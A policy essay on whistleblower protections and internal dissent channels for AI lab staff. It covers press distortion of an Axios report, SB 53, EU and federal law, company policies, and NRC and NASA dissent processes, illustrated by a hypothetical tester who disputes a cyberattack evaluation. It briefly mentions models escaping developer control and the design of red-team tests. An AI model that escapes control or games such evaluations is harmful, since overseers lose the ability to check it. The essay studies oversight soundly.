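In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that "many employees" at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The evidence came from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, some of whom worked elsewhere. Some of these sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

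In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed that many employees were worried.

The story does not specify how many employees "many" means. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people. A reporter with good contacts could find 25 sources whether 500 employees were alarmed or 9,000. The number of sources makes it less likely that the story rests on one person's grudge, but it doesn't measure opinion across the companies. A petition gives a firmer minimum for a related view. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about deliberately controlling the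 speed of AI development. A person could sign it without believing that current models are too dangerous to release.

Other outlets and politicians restated the story within hours. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) copied the opening paragraph word for word. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) kept "many employees" and "more than two dozen sources" in the article but described the staff as "secretly terrified" in the headline.

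Raw Story also quoted members of Congress. Representative Greg Casar wrote that "employees at the AI labs" said their models were too powerful to be safe. He didn't say how many employees, or that some of the sources didn't work at the labs. Senator Brian Schatz wrote that "the alarm is nearly universal". He may also have had earlier warnings in mind, but Mills's story doesn't support "universal", and it describes insiders who thought the problem was fixable. Casar also wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, which would at least have removed an intermediary.

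Two days later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) changed the complaint about management. Mills had written that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, but The New Voice of Ukraine reported that staff accused management of already putting the technology race ahead of safety.

The same article also weakened Hubinger's September estimate of more than 10 percent by reporting it as a "nonzero chance" that AI could destroy humanity. Even people who think the risk is one in a billion could agree with that wording.

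Mills's sources had at least heard the subject discussed at work, since the story was about internal debates. It is not known whether they took part in those debates or used any formal channel. Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. That suggests these employees saw little point in raising the risks with executives, but it could also mean they had tried and failed to persuade them.

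### How the claims changed

The table sorts some of these changes by type.

| Change | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lost uncertainty | Staff fear that executives will put profits first | Staff accuse management of putting the race first (The New Voice of Ukraine) |
| Lost denominator | 81 of 162 people who answered one question | Half of AI researchers (Harris) |
| Lost denominator | "Many employees", according to two dozen sources | "Nearly universal" alarm (Schatz) |
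| Merged sources | Three people with three different deadlines | Three researchers warn about "this decade" (VandeHei and Allen) |
| Merged sources | One researcher's accusation | The trio's accusation (ABC News) |
| Changed label | A researcher who resigned | An "Anthropic whistleblower" (CBS News) |
| No loss | The opening of the Axios story | The same words (Slashdot) |

Most of the changes made a claim sound stronger or more widely shared, but the "nonzero chance" example made one sound weaker. Several of the worst changes were in headlines above more accurate articles, so people who read the full article were better informed than those who saw only a link. These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often each type of error occurs.

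Readers can undo many of these changes by finding the earlier version, as Mitchell did with the survey. A missing denominator is harder to recover if nobody collected it. Neither Coxon's post nor Mills's story gives the share of lab employees who think the models are too dangerous, and interviewing another two dozen people wouldn't reveal it. Measuring that share would take a survey that both worried and unworried staff trusted enough to answer.

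## What protection and channels do AI lab staff have now?

The lab employees who spoke to Axios could have claimed little legal protection if their employers had identified them. California and the European Union protect AI staff who report some dangers to a manager or the government. A bill in the US Congress would do the same nationwide, but neither it nor California's protections cover staff who talk to journalists.

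### California's SB 53

California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and gives extra duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It forbids retaliation against employees who report that their company has broken this law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

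A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

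The law puts Mara in a much stronger position if she finds that the testers used the wrong version of the model. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own policy may also be breaking the law, and the state can fine it up to $1 million. Making a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk also breaks the law.

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that protecting only reports about broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 partly avoids this because it also protects reports of danger and requires every large developer to write a framework. But a company could still reduce its exposure by replacing a numerical threshold, such as 20 percent, with a promise to consider the results carefully.

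It's less clear whether the law covers Mara's disagreement about the 14 percent. She doesn't have to be right, because the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But she and her manager disagree about how likely an incident is, and the law specifies how bad the incident would have to be but not how likely, beyond calling the risk "foreseeable and material". The part about human oversight could also be a problem, because a model that attacks a power grid by itself would count, but one that helps a human attacker at every step might not.

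The new protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Mara runs or reviews safety tests, so she should qualify. A colleague who trains models and notices the same problem might not. Contractors wouldn't qualify, although an earlier version of the bill included them, according to a California Assembly analysis. Employees outside the definition can still report a breach of the law under California's general whistleblower statute, but that statute doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no rule.

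Covered employees can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority, and that the law doesn't specify whether it means the state or the federal Attorney General. It probably means the state Attorney General, who must report to California's legislature under another part of the law.

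Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and a good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

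If Mara used this channel, her manager could no longer keep the dispute about repeated attempts from the directors by leaving it out of a briefing. But the directors might not hear of it for three months, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can step in before the case is over. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that the penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The Attorney General could therefore pass Mara's second complaint to another agency, but might be unable to do more.

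From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. These summaries may provide the first official figures on how often lab staff take a concern to the state.

### European and British law

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Staff can use it to anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act and answer follow-up questions.

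The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, as Transformer notes, but it has covered breaches of the AI Act in their own right only since 2 August 2026. Under the directive, people can report to an authority without going to their employer first. Those who use an internal channel should get an acknowledgement within seven days and an answer within three months.

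The directive protects disclosures to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. It also covers contractors, former staff and people who help someone report.

The person must still have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Mara could therefore present a disagreement about risk as a breach by arguing that a test that ignores repeated attempts is an inadequate assessment. It is uncertain whether an authority would accept that argument. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for an engineer fired by a Californian company in San Francisco.

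Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and Britain has an older law that protects workers who reasonably believe someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken a rule. In some circumstances, the law also covers disclosures to journalists.

### The bill in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support.

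*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that two of the senators offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In mid-October there were still two versions of the bill, one that had passed the House and one from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). To become law, the amendment would have to be in the version that both chambers finally agree on.

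The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report to a regulator, the police, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. A person who lost their job for reporting would get it back with double the lost pay, and no contract could take these rights away.

The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The second category is broader than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack and warned the government would have had any protection under current law. SB 53 might not have helped, since an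 attack of that kind need not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. This would matter in cases of technical dissent like Mara's, where the manager did respond. But the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" there was a violation, so she would not have to prove the response was inadequate. An employer might fairly reply that the words protect companies that take a concern seriously and then reject it.

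A second proposal in Congress, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has its own section on AI whistleblowers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so depending on the draft's final wording, lab staff in California could gain federal protections but lose state ones.

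### How the law can push people outside

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court decided that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010, did not protect him because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. AIWI warns lab staff about this ruling.

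Somers had reported internally, as most employers ask. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. It also gives people only 180 days to file a complaint, and offers ordinary back pay instead of double. After the ruling, an employee who wants the stronger protection needs to tell the SEC as well as their manager, before the employer has a chance to retaliate.

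Rewards can have a similar effect. In 2024, the US Department of Justice started a programme that pays people for information about corporate crime. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise, explains why this might encourage employees to skip internal channels. The department pays only for information it doesn't already have, and a company can usually avoid prosecution if it reports the problem itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets certain other conditions. Both sides therefore have a reason to reach the government first, and an employee who complains internally gives the company a chance to do so.

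The SEC's programme offers a partial remedy. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised their concerns at work, so the prospect of a reward evidently doesn't stop most people from reporting internally. Debevoise notes that the SEC awarded only $60 million in fiscal 2025, a steep decline from earlier years.

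These incentives probably matter little for most AI safety concerns. The government pays rewards out of money it recovers for fraud and other offences, and a lab wouldn't be fined just because Mara was right about repeated attempts. If a lab lied to investors about its safety tests, however, it could be fined, and the person who reported it could receive a reward.

### Which disclosures have no protection

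The table compares four disclosures by someone who works for a large AI developer in California. The last column applies if Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as introduced.

| Disclosure | California law now | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Company broke its safety framework, told to a manager or the Attorney General | Protected | Protected if the breach also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed |
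| Catastrophic danger but no broken rule, told to the same people | Protected only for staff who work on such risks | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Serious but smaller danger and no broken rule, told to the same people | Not protected | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Any of these, told to a journalist, campaigner or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

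A few other states go further than California on the third row. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the state whose law covers more than broken rules, but Bullock and Arnold also cite an Illinois law that protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger.

The last row affects people differently depending on how they came to speak to an outsider. Someone who calls a reporter normally knows that the employer would object. Someone who works with an outside evaluator may believe the conversation is part of the job, as some of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the dispute. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators among the people staff can safely report to.

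Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would also not clearly protect evaluators' staff who reported that a lab had misrepresented their results, because these staff usually work for a separate organisation and not for the lab. The lab could end the partnership, and their employer might then have no work for them.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosures when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. That would bring American law closer to the European rules. A court might then have to decide whether an engineer was right to give up on the internal channel.

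### What the companies publish

Company policies can cover concerns that the law leaves out, but staff often can't enforce them. AIWI warns that American employment contracts typically let the company dismiss people at will, and that a promise in a policy may not override this.

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with one of 13 pages, which AIWI considers the most comprehensive from any frontier AI lab. The policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, which includes gaps in red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it). Mara's argument that the test should have allowed ten attempts would fit this category. Subject experts and senior leaders review such concerns, and the board's safety committee may too. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30.

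AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the older policy, and found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had already started the revision. The compliance team now coordinates reports, in response to a complaint that company lawyers had too much control. But AIWI couldn't tell how independent that team is from the lawyers, HR or executives. The policy also doesn't rule out OpenAI using legal privilege to withhold investigation records from an employee who sues.

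The policy gives someone who disagrees with the outcome no way to appeal. This may be the most important omission for technical dissent, because the reviewers could agree with Mara's manager. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may still provide both, so this omission doesn't show that it is breaking the law.

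Anthropic has published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers Mara's first complaint more clearly than her second. AIWI's scorecard still lists OpenAI as the only one of six companies with a public reporting system, either because the scorecard predates Anthropic's policy or because a policy on one kind of breach is not enough to qualify. In January, AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, though Google does publish a general code of conduct. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked about their plans.

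In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, asked several of them about their internal rules. The table combines the companies' answers with AIWI's assessments. A dash means neither source provides the information.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct | None |
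| Covers dangers with no broken rule | Yes | Yes, in its internal policy | Yes, in its internal policy | No, only breaches of law |
| Who receives reports | Compliance team; others including the board | – | Board, compliance, lawyers, personnel department, outside party | Lawyers, personnel department, manager |
| Deadlines | Two working days, then 30 days | – | 7 days, 30 days and a result in 90 | None |
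| Published outcomes | None | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind's stated deadlines are the most generous, and it told the institute that staff could go to a regulator if the company missed them. Its policy is unpublished, so outsiders can't check this answer against it. All four companies also said that those who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without permission. The companies may have given such similar answers because they share good practices, or just because they recognised the best option on the form.

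One of OpenAI's answers shows the risk of relying on such a form. OpenAI chose the option saying its policy fully protects disclosures to outsiders, who in the question included journalists and campaign groups, but its note on that answer mentioned only government agencies.

AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so both have an interest in finding gaps. However, AIWI gave OpenAI considerable credit, and its main complaint is that the other companies haven't published a full policy, which is easy to check.

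None of the six companies on AIWI's scorecard, which also includes Meta and the French company Mistral, publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Some companies in other industries do, including 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites. Without these statistics, staff at an AI lab can read what the company promises but can't tell whether anyone who used the channel got a fair hearing.

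### Self-policing and outside auditors

The White House wants AI companies to police themselves. Koch, who leads AIWI, and two co-authors objected in October. They cited OpenAI's dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous, although the facts of that dispute remain contested. Still, a safety team is clearly weaker if its members can lose their jobs for upsetting executives.

Staff could usefully take technical concerns to an outside auditor, which would have more expertise than a compliance office and more independence than a manager. But the company would normally choose the auditor, and hiring one doesn't by itself let staff take concerns to it. An employee in California who did so would have no clear protection under SB 53, because an auditor is neither a government authority nor someone with authority inside the company.

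### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies worry most about trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these protections could expose them. However, a California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, while several business groups opposed the bill or wanted changes.

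Security is a stronger reason in some cases. If Mara told a reporter that the model succeeded in 14 percent of attempts, she would reveal little that an attacker could use. But the test logs might show an attacker how to break into a real network, and a reporter may not know which pages are dangerous. Details of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them.

The third reason is trust. Researchers need to be able to share half-finished ideas and admit mistakes without expecting them to appear in a newspaper. If executives think any document might leak, they will probably share documents with fewer people, so fewer staff will be able to notice a danger.

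These are better reasons for restricting what staff tell journalists than what they tell regulators. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another agency. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government office or hotline partly because it would reduce the risk that sensitive information reaches competitors.

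OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their agreements with staff may limit public disclosures but not reports to regulators. Anthropic told the institute that its agreements contained no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

The case for keeping the reporting policy itself confidential is less clear. A policy covers whom to contact and how long an answer will take, and AIWI argues that nothing in it would help a competitor. The institute asked companies with private policies why they had not published them. Anthropic replied that it expected to publish more soon, which it later did, and xAI gave no reason.

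## What would make staff at AI labs use internal channels?

Compliance offices can rarely settle a technical disagreement, but some organisations have built channels that can. The best documented one is at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants. NASA and the aviation industry have others.

### The NRC's process for differing opinions

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), employees and contractors can use it to challenge an established technical, legal or policy position, normally after trying to settle the matter informally. They write down what they object to, what could happen if the agency ignores the objection, and what it could do instead.

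| Step | What happens | Target (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies | 10 |
| Quick settlement | The manager may bring both sides together to look for a solution | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | Usually three people, one of them from the filer's own list | 10 |
| Review | The panel investigates and writes a report | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager answers the filer in writing, with reasons | 30 |
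| **Total before any appeal** | | **135** |
| Appeal | The agency's top career official or the commissioners decide | 77 |

The panel's chair normally comes from another office and can't be the filer's boss. The members need relevant expertise and, if possible, should have had no part in the disputed position. They start by writing a short summary of the dispute and asking the filer to agree to it. They must ignore the filer's qualifications and motives, whereas managers in the deaf-effect experiments paid less attention to a warning from someone with a poor reputation.

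The panel only advises, though, and the head of the office that took the disputed position normally makes the decision. When the case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without their name, but managers decide what to release.

Panels sometimes side with the filer, including when the dissent calls for less caution. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a dispute over a 2017 inspection that found five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. An NRC employee argued that the agency was penalising the plant for things that broke no rule, and the panel agreed.

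Six months is too slow for an urgent decision. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where an emergency generator exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one working generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC approved, and staff filed formal objections. Even a panel that met every target in the table would have reported long after the 62 days were over.

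Since 2006, the NRC has also had a non-concurrence process for people who disagree with a draft before it becomes final. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that staff used this process almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with a little over three times a year for differing professional opinions. An AI lab about to release a model would need something closer to non-concurrence.

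### Do NRC staff trust these processes?

Many NRC staff have thought that a formal objection would hurt their careers. In a 1994 survey, 25 percent considered the climate for filing one favourable and 40 percent did not. Some called filing "suicidal to your career". These figures appear in an internal study of reprisal, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study also reports that the share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, although it hardly changed after 2009.

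In 2015, about 62 percent of staff were willing to use one of the two formal processes and about 15 percent were not. Of the unwilling, 82 percent, or about one in eight of all staff, cited fear of negative consequences. According to the study, people who are afraid to raise concerns internally may take them to Congress, interest groups or the media, or say nothing.

People who had filed objections were more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three-quarters of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63 percent felt excluded from work activities. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before it decided. So few people file objections that the NRC blacked out results like these in its own study to protect their identities. Those with a grievance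 also had more reason to answer the survey. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings had dropped after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that filing was the cause.

Filers seem fairly tolerant of delay. Most differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120. Yet POGO cites a 2013 survey in which 89 percent of filers who responded thought the panel's review was timely.

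Most staff still lack confidence in the processes. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed 2,132 employees, no more than half of the answers about the processes were favourable, and non-supervisors answered significantly less favourably than the agency as a whole. In June 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) brought together former commissioners, senior managers and staff to discuss the agency's culture, and one of the four sessions was about improving how the NRC handles differing opinions.

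### NASA's separate technical authority

Engineers may also keep quiet because the people above them are trying to meet a launch date. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to look for damage, but managers did not pursue the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this decision wrong but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required evidence that it was safe.

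The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA adopted a version of this. Specialists in engineering, safety and health now have their own chain of command alongside that of the project managers, and a project needs their agreement to depart from the requirements they control. If Mara's company had worked this way, each exception to its 20 percent threshold would have needed approval from someone with no release date to meet.

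NASA also has a procedure for dissent. Staff can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. If they dissent, both sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of management. In an emergency they can present the dispute together in person and write it up later. A dissenter who loses can appeal all the way to the head of NASA.

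There is little public evidence on how well this works. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compared the NRC's processes with those of other organisations and noted that NASA assessed how well its own performed only through staff survey questions.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier and reported it to their own company, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports instead.

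Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and return the part of the form with the sender's name. They add many reports to a public database and send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

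The FAA also gives people a reason to report. It generally won't fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they report it within 10 days and have had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which strongly suggests that people trust it. The number of reports doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, since NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. It also doesn't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

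AI labs would find this design hard to copy. Pilots mainly needed protection from the regulator, whereas Mara needs it from her employer, so a neutral body would have to be outside the company. Removing her name wouldn't hide her identity, because her manager would recognise her argument. But a body that served several labs could wait until it had similar reports from two or three of them, then warn the whole industry about tests that allow only one attempt. That would make it harder to tell who had complained, and would spread a lesson that might otherwise stay inside one company.

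### Do busy hotlines prevent lawsuits?

Some executives may think a quiet hotline means that all is well. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. They summarised an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which describes what later happened at companies that used their systems more. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use.

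| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* adds that companies with more reports also received fewer and smaller government fines.

The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, as Stubben and Welch suggest, but good management could also explain the pattern. Suppose well-run companies each receive 100 reports and four lawsuits a year, while badly run ones receive 50 reports and six lawsuits. The companies with twice as many reports then have a third fewer lawsuits, even if the hotline has no effect. Stubben and Welch did find that companies with weaker governance used their systems less. But serious problems could also bring a company both more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of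 the hotline's benefit.

One study of internal reporting systems found no evidence that companies that received more internal reports were also reported to regulators more often. That should reassure an employer who worries that inviting complaints will encourage people to complain elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a good hotline keeps concerns inside the company. The reports also covered subjects such as harassment, theft and accounting, so they are a poor guide to disputes about whether a model is safe.

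### What a lab's channel would need

In Beri and Baker's sample of well-known whistleblowers, fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40 to 80 percent of cases. A channel for technical dissent has to address all three, as well as the lack of anyone inside who can judge the argument.

| Requirement | Reason to go outside that it addresses | Closest working model |
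|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake in the release receives the concern | The manager made the disputed judgement | NASA's technical authority |
| Technical experts judge it | The compliance office has no rule to apply | The NRC's panel |
| The company answers in writing before it acts | The employee expects to be ignored | The NRC's non-concurrence process |
| The author can appeal to the board | Directors never hear about the dispute | Appeals to the NRC's commissioners or the head of NASA |
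| The company publishes counts and outcomes | Staff can't tell whether the channel works | The NRC's yearly counts |
| The author approves the text that others will read | Summaries lose important qualifiers | The NRC's agreed summary; NASA's joint document |

**Independence** has to extend to whoever makes the final decision. The NRC's panel is fairly independent, but the person it advises often has a position to defend. A lab could give the decision to someone outside the product team, or at least require the decision-maker to explain any rejection in writing. Harrison notes that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) managers have to do this when they reject a reviewer's recommendation.

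**Published counts** of objections are easy to misread. The NRC publishes the number each year, but Harrison's interviewees widely agreed that it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. It may fall because managers have started to listen or because staff have given up. A lab should therefore also publish how long reviews took, how many changed a decision and how many people appealed. If a lab had only two or three cases a year, these figures might identify someone, so an outside body could combine them with other labs' figures. Making differing opinions visible seems to help, since the FDA's survey results improved after it made them much easier to see.

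**An approved text** protects against distortion by managers as well as reporters. According to POGO, a House committee demanded a 1974–75 memo in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had criticised American policy on Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, persuaded the committee to accept an "amalgamation" of several memos instead. Boyatt said that officials had cut up his memo and mixed it with other material to disguise it. The government took more than 30 years to release the original.

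None of this will help much if dissenting damages people's careers. AIWI notes that OpenAI promises follow-up checks 30 to 45 days after it closes a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment. That is a good start, but people who filed dissents at the NRC complained about performance reviews, which may come much later. For a year or two after each dissent, a lab could compare the dissenter's ratings and assignments with those of similar colleagues.

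### Advice from outside, and evaluators inside

Some people aren't sure whether they have a concern worth raising. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets staff at AI labs anonymously ask independent experts questions over a secure platform without revealing confidential information. The person asking helps choose the expert. Mara could ask whether a test that allows only one attempt is a good measure of what a persistent attacker could do.

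Asking the expert would be safer than asking a former colleague, who might start a rumour. It could also stop a mistaken concern before it reaches anybody else. But the expert, like the colleague, couldn't tell her whether the attempts are independent without seeing the test logs.

Evaluators who work inside a lab could look at the logs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that includes such evaluators, mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. The NRC similarly stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants. It has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one plant, to stop them from becoming too close to its staff.

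An evaluator based in the company's offices could repeat Mara's test within days and would already understand how the company works. Staff would need written permission to speak freely to evaluators, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. If the company could remove an evaluator, staff might see the evaluator as little different from another manager.

### Two weeks before a release

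Suppose Mara raises her doubt about the power-grid test two weeks before the company plans to release the model. The table compares an ordinary hotline with a process that meets the six requirements.

| Day | Ordinary hotline | Improved process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara reports that the test understates the danger | Mara and her manager each state their case on a shared page |
| 3 | The company acknowledges her report | Three reviewers agree with both of them on what to test |
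| 4–8 | An investigator checks whether anyone broke the safety policy | The reviewers repeat the test, with ten attempts in each run |
| 9 | The investigator finds no breach | The reviewers report their results |
| 10 | Mara is still waiting | The head of safety answers in writing |
| 12 | Mara is still waiting | A board committee hears her appeal |
| 14 | The company releases the model | The company releases, changes or delays the model |
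| 30 | Mara learns that her report was unsubstantiated | |

Everyone involved in the hotline case could be honest and competent. The investigator was looking for a broken rule, and there wasn't one. The directors hear that the model passed with 14 percent and that there are no open compliance problems. Mara now has good reason to think reporting internally is futile, and she might call the campaigner.

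In the improved process, the reviewers do 50 runs of ten attempts each. If the attempts are independent, as Mara assumed, the model should break in at least once in about 39 of the 50 runs. If all ten attempts in a run have the same outcome, it should break in during only about seven runs.

Suppose it breaks in during 22 of 50 runs, or 44 percent. With that many runs, chance could move the figure by about 14 points in either direction, so the result fits neither 14 percent nor 78 percent. Mara was right that a single attempt understates the danger, but the attempts are not independent, as her manager said. The manager had also argued that repeated failures would alert the defenders, but the reviewers write that they could not test this because the simulation contains no defenders.

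The company still has to decide what to do about the 44 percent. Its policy sets a threshold only for single attempts, so no one has broken the policy. The head of safety could approve releasing the model with a system that blocks repeated break-in attempts, or wait until the team has tested the model against defenders. Mara might disagree with either choice. But the directors would know about the dispute, and any regulator or reporter who later saw the shared page would also see the qualifiers and her manager's reply.

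### Could better channels just absorb dissent?

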